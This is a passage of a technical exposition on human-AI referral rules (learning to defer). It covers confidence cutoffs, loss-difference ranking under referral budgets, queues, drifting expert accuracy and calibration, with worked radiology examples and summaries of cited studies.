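Jitkrittum and colleagues describe two kinds of case in which a confidence cutoff refers the wrong inputs to the second decision-maker, and they found both effects in image classification experiments. In one, the second decision-maker is a specialist who is almost always right on some inputs and close to guessing on the rest. The first model's low confidence does not show whether an input belongs to the specialist's field.

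Suppose a hospital's radiologist specialises in adults, and 20% of the X-rays are of infants. The fee is 0.05.

| X-rays | Share | Tool | Radiologist | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infants | 20% | 0.75 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| Adults, unclear | 40% | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| Adults, clear | 40% | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The best rule refers only the unclear adult X-rays and has an average loss of 0.090. Any cutoff that refers these X-rays also refers the infant X-rays, because the tool is least confident about infants. The average loss is 0.122 if the tool decides every case and 0.110 with the best cutoff. The best cutoff therefore achieves three eighths of the reduction that the best rule achieves. A cutoff of 0.8 would refer only the infant X-rays and raise the average loss to 0.142.

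In the other kind of case, the label is close to random given anything the two decision-makers can observe. With $K$ labels, both are then right about one time in $K$, so referral adds the fee without improving accuracy. Yet a confidence cutoff refers these cases first because they have the lowest confidence.

The tool may therefore have a low confidence, such as 0.6, either because it lacks the patient's history, which would settle the question, or because only a biopsy could settle it. The radiologist helps a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the second, though the tool's confidence is the same in both.

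### The best rule that uses only confidence

A hospital that has only the tool's confidence must treat all X-rays with the same confidence alike. Let $\bar a(s)$ be the radiologist's average accuracy on X-rays with confidence $s$. In the exact theory the tool is right on a share $s$ of them. The hospital can choose separately for each value of $s$, so the best rule of this kind refers when

$$\bar a(s) - s > f.$$

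The referral region can consist of several separate intervals of confidence. Suppose the radiologist is right on 95% of X-rays where the model's confidence is 0.7, 80% where it is 0.8 and 98% where it is 0.88. With a referral fee of 0.05, the hospital should refer X-rays around 0.7 and 0.88, but not those around 0.8.

The radiologist's 80% accuracy might be an average of 95% on adults and 65% on an equal number of infants. A rule that also used the patient's age would refer the adults and save 0.10 on each. The confidence-only rule misses this saving because the average gain at a confidence of 0.8 is zero.

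Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, built a medical referral system called CoDoC. It receives a diagnostic AI's score but not the image. From past cases with a known diagnosis and a clinician's recorded opinion, it estimates an "advantage function" that compares the clinicians with the AI at each score. A weight in this function sets how much sensitivity counts relative to specificity. CoDoC refers a case when the clinicians have the advantage at its score, so the referral region begins and ends where the function crosses zero.

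CoDoC was tested on chest X-rays of 23,954 people screened for tuberculosis in Dhaka, with half of them used for training. Radiologists and five commercial AI systems had each read the X-rays, and a genetic test of sputum gave the reference answer. For three of the AI systems, CoDoC sent between a quarter and a third of the cases to a radiologist and raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points over the AI alone, with no meaningful loss of sensitivity. It did not improve on the other two systems, which were the most accurate.

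To find out whether a better rule could have helped those two systems, Dvijotham and colleagues allowed up to ten separate referral regions and fitted them directly to the test cases. This would be invalid in a normal evaluation, but here it gives an upper limit on what a rule based on the score could achieve. That limit was very close to the performance of the AI alone. The radiologists may still have been better than these systems on some kinds of X-ray. If so, they must have been worse on other X-rays with the same scores, and only a rule with more information than the score could separate the two groups.

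Sometimes the score is a good enough substitute for that information. In British breast screening, the AI had much lower specificity than the human reader for women over 70. CoDoC referred more of these women, although it never received their ages. This recovered much of the lost performance for them, but CoDoC didn't outperform the reader.

### When people respond to what they receive

The derivations above assume that the rule does not affect $a(x)$. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied what happens when people react to the rule. They asked online participants to judge whether statements were true or false. GPT-4o, a leading model when they ran the experiment in 2024, had estimated the probability $x$ that each statement was true. Participants saw this estimate and could also search the web.

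In this design, when the model's probability $x$ is calibrated, its answer is right with probability $\max\{x, 1-x\}$. Agarwal and colleagues write $V(x)$ for the participants' accuracy when they see $x$. With no review fee, the best rule refers a statement when $V(x)$ is at least $\max\{x, 1-x\}$.

A rational person who saw $x$ would never do worse than the model, since they could always copy its answer. The participants, however, did worse when $x$ was close to 0 or 1, because they gave too much weight to their own information. They did better than the model on uncertain statements. Human and model accuracy therefore crossed once as the model's confidence increased, and the best policy was to automate the confident cases and refer the rest. In a second experiment, this policy was significantly more accurate than automating everything. Showing participants the model's probability on the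 referred statements added almost nothing to accuracy.

In this task, participants who didn't see the model's probabilities gave assessments that correlated only weakly with those probabilities, at 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. Agarwal and colleagues note that automation would outperform any collaboration when the person's information is a subset of the model's, which fits the inequality at the start of this section.

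Their framework also shows why $a(x)$ may depend on the rule. Suppose participants don't see $x$ but know which kinds of statement the system refers. If the model's probabilities on the referred statements average 0.5, participants should start by giving each one a 50% chance of being true, and their accuracy is $V(0.5)$. If the system starts to refer more statements with high model probabilities, the average rises, and so does the participants' starting estimate for every referred statement. Their accuracy then changes even on statements that the system was already referring, so a rule based on accuracies measured under one policy can be wrong under another. Agarwal and colleagues say that earlier work on referral ignored this effect.

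An August 2026 revision of the paper estimates the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming that people's accuracy at each stated probability is the same as it was with the older model. The best policy still refers a substantial share of statements, though a much smaller one than before, and is only negligibly more accurate than full automation. Even a small review fee would probably outweigh that gain.

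### Accuracy that drifts over time

A person's accuracy can also change during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. They give human accuracy a time index and derive the best rule, which compares $m(x)$ with the person's accuracy at that moment. With a review fee added, the system should refer case $x$ at time $t$ when

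$$a_t(x) - m(x) > f.$$

If human accuracy $a_t$ varies with time but not between cases, the optimal policy is Chow's rule with a moving cutoff, $a_t - f$. Suppose a radiologist is right on 95% of X-rays in the morning and 85% in the afternoon, and the fee is 0.05. The cutoff should be 0.90 in the morning and 0.80 in the afternoon. A hospital that used the radiologist's average accuracy would set it at 0.85 all day. It would then keep a morning X-ray with model confidence 0.88, where referral would raise expected accuracy by more than the fee (0.07), and refer an afternoon X-ray with confidence 0.82, where the gain is less than the fee (0.03).

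Mou and colleagues trained systems to adjust in this way. One version learns a separate referral score for each position in a sequence of cases. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier cases, including whether the person's last checked answer was right. The comparison system learned one rule for every position.

In their main test, the systems classified small photographs in sequences of 50 and could refer any of them to a simulated person. The simulated accuracy followed that of three real annotators, whose performance changed over a session. Both versions beat the comparison system for all three, by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points. The gain was largest for an annotator whose accuracy fell sharply after the thirtieth image. In these simulations the person's accuracy depended only on the position in the sequence, so the moving cutoff was exactly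 the best possible policy.

Real answers also depend on the image, so Mou and colleagues replayed the 200 answers that each annotator had given. The recurrent version gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, and only the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. They also simulated a radiologist whose accuracy declined over each working day. The improvement was clear here too, but they had exaggerated this decline to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the result probably overstates what a hospital would gain.

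Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern. Without feedback about the person's answers, the recurrent version lost at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the person departed from the pattern, for example during a temporary drop in accuracy.

Feedback is limited because the system can check a person's answers only on the cases it refers. If it stops referring cases to a tired radiologist, it won't be able to tell when the radiologist has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest still referring an occasional case to check.

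Their simulated experts get tired at the same rate however many cases the system refers. They also describe work by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that models accuracy as a function of accumulated workload. In such a model, a referral can cause errors in later cases. If reading one X-ray lowers the radiologist's accuracy on each of the next 50 by 0.0002, it causes an extra 0.01 errors on average, and the hospital should add 0.01 to the referral fee $f$.

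## A limited budget for referrals: ranking cases by loss difference

When human accuracy differs from case to case, the hospital should refer every X-ray on which the radiologist's advantage over the tool exceeds the review fee. There may be more of these X-rays than the radiologists have time to read. The earlier solution for a quota was to refer the cases with the highest conditional risk, but that relied on radiologists being equally accurate on every X-ray. If they aren't, they may do no better than the tool on the riskiest cases.

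Let $R(x)$ be the conditional risk, as before, and let $H(x)$ be the person's expected loss on the same case. The *loss difference* is

$$d(x) = R(x) - H(x),$$

the amount that a referral saves. When every wrong label costs 1, it equals $a(x) - m(x)$, the gain from the previous section. With unequal error costs it still applies, since both losses can weigh a miss more heavily than a false alarm. The *referral budget* $b$ is the same limit as the earlier quota. Okati and colleagues state the problem as

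$$\text{minimise } \mathbb{E}_x\big[(1 - r(x))\,R(x) + r(x)\,H(x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_x[r(x)] \le b.$$

The average loss equals $\mathbb{E}_x[R(x)] - \mathbb{E}_x[r(x)\,d(x)]$. The first term is the average loss from automating every case, which no referral rule can change. So the hospital should make the second term, the average reduction in loss from referrals, as large as the budget allows.

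### The price of a referral

Suppose the hospital refers an X-ray only if doing so lowers the expected loss by more than a threshold $\tau$, measured in wrong labels. At $\tau = 0$, the hospital refers every X-ray on which the radiologist has the lower expected loss. If those referrals fit within the budget, $\tau$ stays at zero. Otherwise the hospital raises $\tau$ until the number of referrals fits.

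Okati and colleagues prove that this is the best policy. Their rule refers a case when $d(x) > t$, where the price is

$$t = \underset{\tau \ge 0}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; G(\tau), \qquad G(\tau) = \tau b + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(d(x) - \tau,\, 0)\big].$$

They use Lagrangian duality, a general method for optimising under limits. A shorter argument reaches the same rule:

1. Take any rule $r$ that keeps to the budget and any price $\tau \ge 0$. Its saving is $\mathbb{E}[r\,d] = \mathbb{E}[r\,(d - \tau)] + \tau\,\mathbb{E}[r]$.
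2. Since $r$ is between 0 and 1, $r\,(d - \tau)$ is never more than $\max(d - \tau, 0)$. The budget ensures that $\mathbb{E}[r]$ is at most $b$. The saving is therefore at most $G(\tau)$, whichever rule and price we chose.
3. The saving equals $G(\tau)$ if the rule refers every case with $d > \tau$ and no case with $d < \tau$, and either uses the whole budget or has a price of zero.
4. A rule that meets these conditions at some price has reached a ceiling that applies to all rules, so no rule can save more.

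The hospital can find such a rule by raising $\tau$ from zero. The share of cases with $d(x) > \tau$ falls as $\tau$ rises, and the hospital stops as soon as that share is at most $b$. If $\tau$ is then above zero and no positive share of cases has a loss difference of exactly $\tau$, the rule uses the whole budget.

The formula for $t$ describes the same search. The slope of $G$ at $\tau$ is $b$ minus the share of cases with $d(x) > \tau$. The slope is negative when $\tau$ is so low that more cases qualify than the budget allows, and positive when $\tau$ is so high that fewer do. $G$ is lowest where the share of qualifying cases equals $b$, and its value there is the largest possible reduction in loss.

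The cutoff $t$ also measures the value of more radiologist time. A slightly larger budget lets the hospital refer cases right at the cutoff, and each of these referrals reduces expected loss by $t$.

Economists call $t$ a *shadow price*. According to *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026), Bhattacharya and Dupas showed in 2012 that the best policy for assigning treatments under a budget is to treat the people whose expected benefit exceeds a threshold. This is the same kind of rule, since a referral can be seen as a treatment whose benefit is the loss difference. The 2026 paper also requires treating some minimum share of people, which adds a second shadow price.

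*A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) extends the idea to any number of limits, using a generalisation of the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The original lemma finds the statistical test most likely to reject a false hypothesis, given a limit on how often it may reject a true one. The generalised version gives each limit its own weight. Suppose a hospital also limits how much the rate of positive diagnoses may differ between two groups of patients. The referral rule must then depend on how likely the radiologist is to say "positive" on each X-ray, as well as how likely the radiologist is to be right.

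### When the budget rule is a confidence cutoff

If the person's expected loss is the same number $H$ on every case, then $d(x) = R(x) - H$, and ranking by loss difference gives the same order as ranking by conditional risk. When all errors cost 1, $H = 1 - a$ and the condition $d(x) > t$ becomes

$$m(x) < a - t.$$

The cutoff $a - t$ is $a - f$ with the price $t$ in place of the review fee $f$. In the evenly spread example with a 60% quota, the price is 0.1, the same as the implied cost of a reading. A hospital that both pays a fee and faces a limit should use $a - f - t$, where $t$ is the extra amount that the limit adds to the fee.

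When human accuracy varies, the two rankings can come apart. Suppose a hospital's X-rays are of four equally common kinds:

| Kind of X-ray | Tool's accuracy, $m$ | Radiologist's accuracy, $a$ | Loss difference, $a - m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Atypical | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Clear | 0.98 | 0.92 | −0.06 |

The tool alone is right on 78.25% of X-rays and the radiologist alone on 84.25%. A confidence cutoff refers the blurred X-rays first, then the atypical, the ordinary and the clear ones. The loss-difference rule starts with the atypical X-rays. These are the accuracies of the combined system:

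| Referral budget | Confidence cutoff | Loss-difference rule |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 78.25% | 84.50% |
| 50% | 84.50% | 85.75% |
| 75% | 85.75% | 85.75% |
| 100% | 84.25% | 85.75% |

At a budget of 25%, the confidence cutoff refers only blurred X-rays to the radiologist and gains nothing. It needs twice that budget to reach the 84.5% that the loss-difference rule achieves at 25%.

When the budget is above 50%, the loss-difference rule leaves some of it unused. Only blurred and clear X-rays remain, and the radiologist is no better than the tool on the blurred ones and worse on the clear ones, so more referrals would not improve accuracy. With a budget of 75%, the confidence cutoff matches the rule's accuracy, but the radiologist reads 75% of the X-rays instead of 50%. With a budget of 100%, using all of it would lower accuracy by 1.5 points because the clear X-rays would also go to the radiologist.

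Okati and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones, both of which rank cases by the model's confidence. The first always refers the full share $b$. The second assumes that people are equally accurate on every case and stops referring when the model's confidence reaches the average human accuracy, which is 0.8425 in the table. It would never refer the ordinary X-rays, on which the tool's confidence is 0.85, so its accuracy would stay at 84.5% for every budget of 50% or more. This stopping point keeps the clear X-rays from being referred but also excludes some worthwhile referrals.

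### Why ties need a random choice

Now suppose the budget is 30%. The hospital can refer all the atypical X-rays, which are 25% of the total, and has room for another 5%. The ordinary X-rays come next, but they are also 25% of the total, so they don't all fit. The formula for $t$ gives $0.05$, which is exactly the loss difference on the ordinary X-rays. They don't satisfy $d(x) > t$, so the rule refers only the atypical ones. Its accuracy is 84.5%, the same as with a budget of 25%.

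The hospital does better if it refers each ordinary X-ray with probability 0.2, which uses the remaining 5% and raises accuracy to 84.75%. That is also the ceiling, because $G(0.05) = 0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.25 \times 0.20 = 0.065$, and 78.25% plus 6.5 points is 84.75%. In general, the hospital should refer a case with $d(x) = t$ with probability

$$\nu = \frac{b - P(d(x) > t)}{P(d(x) = t)}.$$

Omitting this step can greatly reduce accuracy. With a budget of 20%, the threshold for the loss difference rises to 0.25, which is exactly the loss difference on the atypical X-rays, so the rule refers nothing and accuracy is 78.25%. Referring four in five of the atypical X-rays would raise accuracy to 83.25%.

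Okati and colleagues state their theorem for deterministic rules, which always treat identical inputs alike. As the example shows, the theorem then needs the extra assumption that no sizeable group of cases has a loss difference exactly equal to the price. The proof uses duality to find the value of the best saving and a price. The gap is in its last step, which derives the rule from the price. Charusaie and Samadi criticise another paper for taking this step, because it is valid only if the solution is already known to be unique.

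They also prove that finding the best deterministic rule under a budget is NP-hard when there are finitely many possible inputs, meaning that no known method solves every large instance quickly. The problem resembles packing a bag with items of different sizes. Suppose the budget is 30% and three groups of X-rays are worth referring. Group P is 20% of all X-rays, and referring one of them reduces its expected loss by 0.20. Groups Q and R are 15% each, with a reduction of 0.15 per X-ray. Referring P reduces the average loss over all X-rays by 0.040 and leaves room for another 10% of X-rays, which is too little for all of Q or all of R. Referring Q and R fills the budget and reduces the average loss by 0.045, although P has the larger loss difference. The number of combinations to check grows with the number of groups. A randomized rule avoids this problem by referring all of P and a random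 two thirds of Q, which fills the budget and reduces the average loss by 0.055.

Medical statisticians face the same issue when a treatment is scarce. *Estimation and Evaluation of the Resource-Constrained Optimal Dynamic Treatment Rule* (2025), which concerns keeping patients in HIV care, describes a rule that assigns the remaining treatments at random among people with the same expected benefit. As with the earlier quota, ties hardly matter if loss differences vary continuously. They matter when the hospital sorts cases into a few broad groups, as it must if its estimates of human accuracy are averages over those groups.

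### Reviews that take different amounts of time

A limit on the number of referrals makes sense only if every review takes about the same time. If they don't, the hospital should limit minutes instead. Let $w(x)$ be the expected time to review case $x$, and let $B$ be the minutes available per incoming X-ray. The earlier proof works with $\tau\,w(x)$ in place of $\tau$, so the price is now a price per minute, and the hospital refers a case when

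$$\frac{d(x)}{w(x)} > t.$$

Suppose that 1,000 X-rays arrive each day, 250 of each kind, and the radiologists have 500 minutes. An atypical X-ray takes 10 minutes to read and an ordinary one takes 1 minute. Ranking by loss difference puts the atypical ones first, so the radiologists read 50 of them and prevent 12.5 errors on average. But reading atypical X-rays prevents only 0.025 errors per minute, compared with 0.05 for ordinary ones. If the radiologists read all 250 ordinary X-rays first and then spend the other 250 minutes on 25 atypical ones, they prevent 18.75 errors on average.

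Kalashnov, Munro and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs*, prove this result for treatments with varying costs, including the random choice at the cutoff. They note that it follows from Dantzig's 1957 solution to the fractional knapsack problem, where part of an item can be packed. One of their examples is an intensive care unit with too few beds. Admission raises a type A patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points but takes up a bed for 20 days. It raises a type B patient's chance by 5 points and takes up a bed for 5 days. For every 100 beds, admitting only type A patients saves 0.5 lives per day on average, while admitting only type B patients saves one.

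The hospital often can't know in advance how long a review will take. Kalashnov and colleagues stress that it should then divide the expected gain by the expected time, and not average the ratios for individual cases. Suppose a group of X-rays that look alike all have a gain of 0.10, but half take 1 minute to review and half take 9. The average time is 5 minutes, so the group's gain is 0.02 per minute. The average of the individual ratios is about 0.056, nearly three times as high, but that figure would be relevant only if the hospital could choose the quick ones.

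Priority scores don't depend on the budget, so a hospital that gains an extra hour of radiologist time keeps referring the same X-rays and adds the next ones on the list. The best deterministic rule, however, can drop cases when the budget grows. In the packing example, it refers group P at a budget of 20%, but replaces P with Q and R at 30%. *Individualized treatment rules under stochastic treatment cost constraints* (2022) likewise treats each group of similar people as an item in a fractional knapsack, and gives the treatment probability at the boundary that uses up the budget exactly.

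### Retinal images and the reallocation of doctors' time

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration of these ideas in medicine in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*. Their framework is more general than one that only limits the number of referrals. The hospital has a limited amount of human effort, measured for example in doctors' opinions or minutes of a doctor's time, and can spend more of it on some cases than on others. Automating a case frees effort for the rest. The hospital chooses which cases to automate and how much effort to spend on each of the others, so as to minimise the total loss.

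Solving that problem exactly requires knowing how each case's error rate falls with effort, so Raghu and colleagues used a simpler method. They divided the effort equally among the cases they didn't automate. If there is one doctor's opinion available per image and the algorithm decides two thirds of the images, each of the others gets three opinions. The method ranks the images by the doctors' expected loss with that much effort minus the algorithm's, and automates those with the largest difference. The right ranking can change with the share automated, because the doctors become more accurate as each remaining image gets more opinions. If three doctors were each right 90% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right 97.2% of the time. Real doctors tend to find the same images hard, so the improvement is usually smaller.

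The test used photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors check for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by high blood sugar. Doctors grade the disease from 1 to 5, and a patient with a grade of 3 or more needs a specialist. Raghu and colleagues trained a neural network on images with a few grades each to decide whether a patient needed a specialist. They set the network's cutoff so that it referred as many patients as the doctors did. For evaluation, they used a smaller set of images that many doctors had graded separately. Each also had a grade that several doctors had agreed on after discussion, which served as the correct answer.

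To estimate the loss difference on each image, they trained two more small networks. One predicted whether the diagnostic network would contradict the doctors' grades. The other predicted whether the doctors would disagree with one another, as a stand-in for the doctors' chance of error. This stand-in would miss images on which doctors agree but are all wrong.

Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the algorithm alone about 4%. Dividing the images between them by the predicted difference in error lowered the rate to about 3.5%. Full automation therefore cut the error rate by about 1.5 percentage points, and triage cut it by about 0.5 more. The doctors had the lower probability of error on about 5% of the images. Raghu and colleagues compared different shares of automation on the evaluation images, so the 3.5% for the best share may be slightly optimistic.

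They also ranked the images by the model's uncertainty, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability that the patient needs a specialist. This score is highest at $p = 0.5$ and, with two labels, gives the same order as low confidence. Ranking by uncertainty did better than using the doctors alone or the algorithm alone, but not as well as using the two error predictors. Ranking by the actual difference in error rates, which no hospital could know in advance, did much better than either. Raghu and colleagues concluded that better estimates of who will err on which image might help patients more than further small improvements in diagnosis.

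Some hospitals would regard a machine's mistake as worse than a doctor's. Let a machine error cost $\lambda$ times as much. The loss difference becomes $\lambda(1 - m) - (1 - a)$, which grows with $\lambda$ unless the machine never errs. For the clear X-rays in the earlier table, it is $0.02\lambda - 0.08$, so the hospital should start referring them once $\lambda$ is above 4. If $m = 1$, however, referral never helps, however large $\lambda$ is. Raghu and colleagues therefore looked for images on which the algorithm made no errors at all. The ranking by uncertainty put 35% of the images ahead of the algorithm's first error, and the ranking by predicted difference put 44% ahead of it. (Having no errors in a sample doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. After 300 images without an error, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%.)

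A second set of images supported the main result less strongly. It had no agreed grades, so Raghu and colleagues used half of each image's grades to set the correct answer and the other half to represent the doctors. Total error was about 10%, partly because these answers were noisier. Combining doctors and algorithm still did better than either alone. But the error-free groups were smaller, and ranking by uncertainty found a larger one than ranking by predicted difference. In one of three training runs, the error predictors placed two of the algorithm's mistakes near the top of the list, which cut the error-free share from 24% to 10%.

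### Cutoffs that move with the remaining budget

The budget in Okati and colleagues' theorem holds on average. With a 25% budget and 1,000 X-rays a day, the rule refers the atypical X-rays, whose number varies from day to day around 250, with a standard deviation of about 14. It exceeds 250 on almost half of all days. If the radiologists can't read more than 250 a day, a fixed threshold on the loss difference will sometimes use up the budget before the day ends.

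A hospital that can wait until evening has no difficulty. It sorts the day's X-rays by loss difference and refers up to 250 from the top, stopping early if the loss difference falls to zero. When it must decide on each X-ray as it arrives, the price should depend on how much of the budget is left. Let $V_k(n)$ be the largest saving that the hospital can expect from the next $k$ X-rays if it has $n$ referrals left. When $k$ more are still to come after the current one, referring it uses up a referral that would otherwise be worth $V_k(n) - V_k(n-1)$. The hospital should refer if

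$$d(x) > V_k(n) - V_k(n-1).$$

In the example with four kinds of X-ray, a hospital with one referral left should use it on the last X-ray of the day if the gain is positive. If one more X-ray is still to come, the gain must exceed 0.075, which is the average gain when negative gains count as zero. An ordinary X-ray, with a gain of 0.05, should then not get the last referral. The required gain rises to 0.119 with two more X-rays to come and 0.237 with ten, because an atypical X-ray is more likely to be among them. If the hospital has two referrals left and only one more X-ray to come, any positive gain is enough, because it can't run out of referrals.

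### Congested reviewers

In many settings a hospital can exceed its referral budget, and the extra cases wait. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people who check AI-written drafts alongside their other work. Checking a draft delays the tasks behind it, so the probability of error needed to justify a check rises as the queue grows, and more drafts go unchecked. This threshold falls when undetected errors do more harm or checking is more effective. Checking more drafts also lengthens the queue, so each further check delays more tasks.

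Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive the best cutoff for such a queue in a paper from October 2026. Queries arrive one at a time, and a language model answers each with some level of confidence. The system either returns the answer or puts the query in a queue for human experts, who are always right. A wrong answer costs $L$ and each referral costs a fixed amount. Each waiting query also adds a small cost per round. Let $M_t(q)$ be the full cost of one more referral in round $t$ with $q$ queries already waiting, including the increase in expected later costs. The best rule refers a query when the model's accuracy at its confidence level is below

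$$1 - \frac{M_t(q)}{L}.$$

This is Chow's rule with a referral cost that depends on the queue. In their experiments, $L = 1$, a referral costs 0.25, waiting costs 0.03 per round, and the experts finish a query in 35% of rounds. Without a queue, the cutoff would be 0.75. In the last round, when only the existing queue remains to be cleared, the formula gives these cutoffs:

| Queries already waiting | Cost of one more referral | Cutoff on accuracy |
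|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The queue holds at most eight queries, and the system cannot refer another when the queue is full. Even when the queue is empty, the cutoff is below 0.75, because a new query will probably wait for at least one round. In earlier rounds the cutoff is at most 0.69, because an extra query can also delay later referrals.

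The system usually doesn't know the model's accuracy at each confidence level, and learns about it only from referred queries, after experts have dealt with them. If the first few reviewed answers at some level happen to be right, a system that relies on the observed average may stop referring that level and never discover its mistake. Saketos and colleagues' method therefore uses a pessimistic estimate of accuracy, which rises towards the observed average as reviews accumulate. Early on, this favours referral and so produces more feedback. They measure performance by *regret*, the extra loss compared with a policy that knows the true accuracies. When those accuracies are clearly different from the cutoffs, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries.

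They tested the method in simulations with two small Qwen models on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions. Each model answered every question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. Treating this share as the probability of being right worked fairly well on the mathematics problems. On the medical questions the share was almost uninformative. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. On those questions, a policy that treated the share as a probability had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best version of the new method. Methods that ignored the queue generally did much worse when the experts were slow, but about as well when every referral was answered immediately.

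The experts in this setup never make mistakes, so the system needs to know only the model's accuracy. If reviewers can make mistakes, it should refer a case when the loss difference exceeds $M_t(q)$, the loss from adding a case to the queue. Saketos and colleagues leave open the possibility that low-confidence queries also take longer to review. A review that takes twice as long delays the cases behind it for about twice as long, so its threshold should be higher too, much as in the ranking by gain per minute.

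## When the model's probabilities are wrong

So far we have assumed that the hospital's tool gives the true probability that its answer is right. A real tool estimates that probability, and its estimates may be too high, too low, or accurate for only some patients. The same error can make one version of the referral rule perform badly without affecting another.

### What each rule needs

When the cost $c$ is stated, the tool only has to place each probability on the correct side of the cutoff $1 - c$, as Charoenphakdee and colleagues showed with their yes-or-no tests. They designed these tests following the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice not to solve a specific problem by first solving a more general one, which here would be estimating every probability.

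They train the test for each label with unequal penalties. A wrong "no" has weight $c$ and a wrong "yes" has weight $1 - c$. For label $k$, "yes" has the lower expected penalty when

$$(1 - \eta_k)(1 - c) < \eta_k\,c, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \eta_k > 1 - c.$$

At $c = 0.15$, each test learns to answer "yes" only when the probability of its label is above 0.85. Developers can train the tests even with loss functions that don't allow probabilities to be recovered, such as the hinge loss. But $c$ is part of the training, so a hospital has to retrain the tests if its referral cost changes.

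Under a referral quota, the tool's probabilities only have to put cases in the right order, as long as the person is equally accurate on every case. When human accuracy varies, the hospital ranks cases by the difference between the tool's expected loss and the person's, so the size of the errors in the tool's probabilities also matters.

Suppose the tool reports half its true probability of error on the four kinds of X-ray from the previous section. On ordinary X-rays, the tool is wrong 15% of the time and the radiologist 10%, so referral is worthwhile, but the tool reports 7.5%, which makes referral look harmful. With a referral budget of 50%, the hospital would refer only the atypical X-rays and get 84.5% of cases right instead of 85.75%, even though halving the reported probabilities doesn't change how the tool ranks the X-rays.

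| Rule | What the tool's probabilities must get right |
|---|---|
| Stated cost | The likeliest label, and the side of the cutoff |
| Error limit | The order of the cases (a labelled sample then shows where to stop) |
| Quota, equally accurate person | The order of the cases |
| Budget, human accuracy varies | The order and sign of the loss differences |

### Errors that keep the order

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, worked out what wrong probabilities cost in yes-or-no decisions. Once the tool has picked a label, whether to refer is a decision of this kind. Let $\bar m(s)$ be the share of answers that are right among those with stated confidence $s$. Plotted against $s$, this is the *calibration curve*. Of all the rules that use only $s$, the best one refers a case when $\bar m(s) < 1 - c$. If the hospital compares $s$ itself with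 $1 - c$, the extra expected loss on a case is

$$|\bar m(s) - (1 - c)|$$

when the two comparisons lead to different decisions, and zero when they agree.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.85 and the tool is overconfident:

- At a stated 0.80 it is right 70% of the time. The hospital refers these X-rays, as it should, so the error of 10 points costs nothing.
- At a stated 0.88 it is right 80% of the time. The hospital acts on these answers when it should refer them, and loses 0.05 on each.
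- At a stated 0.97 it is right 93% of the time. The hospital acts, as it should.

When the decisions differ, the cutoff lies between $s$ and $\bar m(s)$, so the extra loss can't exceed the distance between them. Averaged over all cases, that distance is the *expected calibration error*, the most common measure of miscalibration. Researchers usually estimate it by sorting cases into bands of confidence. A low calibration error guarantees that the hospital loses little compared with the best rule based on the same score, though a high error may also do no harm if it comes from scores far from the cutoff.

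If the calibration curve never falls as $s$ rises, the hospital can avoid the extra loss by moving the cutoff. If the curve reaches 0.85 at a stated confidence of 0.91, a cutoff of 0.91 gives the same decisions as correcting every probability and keeping the cutoff at 0.85. Perez-Lebel and colleagues regard the two repairs as equally demanding because both require the calibration curve, though moving the cutoff requires the curve only near where it crosses 0.85. If the curve rises and falls, a single cutoff may not be enough, and correcting the probabilities is the safer repair.

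A hospital experiment by Doku shows how much a moved cutoff can matter. A program assigned 10,000 hospital stays to one of 12 care pathways, each with a score between 0 and 1 that wasn't designed as a probability. These were the results in five bands of the score:

| Score | Stays | Correct pathway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12–0.30 | 5,561 | 23.1% |
| 0.30–0.47 | 2,913 | 35.9% |
| 0.47–0.65 | 869 | 64.8% |
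| 0.65–0.82 | 424 | 86.1% |
| 0.82–1.00 | 233 | 93.9% |

If a referral costs 0.15, a hospital that read the score as a probability would let the program decide at most the 233 stays in the top band. Lowering the cutoff to 0.65 would add 424 stays. The program's accuracy on those is close to the break-even 85%, with a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the hospital couldn't be sure that the change was an improvement. With either cutoff, more than nine in ten stays would go to a person.

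Repairs of this kind do nothing for a quota because they leave the order of the cases unchanged. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) make this point in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* about *recalibration*, which adjusts a trained model's stated probabilities to match observed frequencies. Some recalibration methods, such as histogram binning, make matters worse. Histogram binning gives every case within a band of confidence the same probability, so if a quota ends inside a band, cases within that band have to be chosen at random.

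The most widely used correction, *temperature scaling*, divides the scores behind a model's probabilities by one number, the temperature. With two labels, this keeps images in the same order of confidence, but with three it may not. Suppose one image has probabilities 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another has 0.58, 0.42 and almost 0. A temperature of 2 is equivalent to taking the square roots of the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. The largest probabilities become 0.46 and 0.54, so the model is now more confident about the second image.

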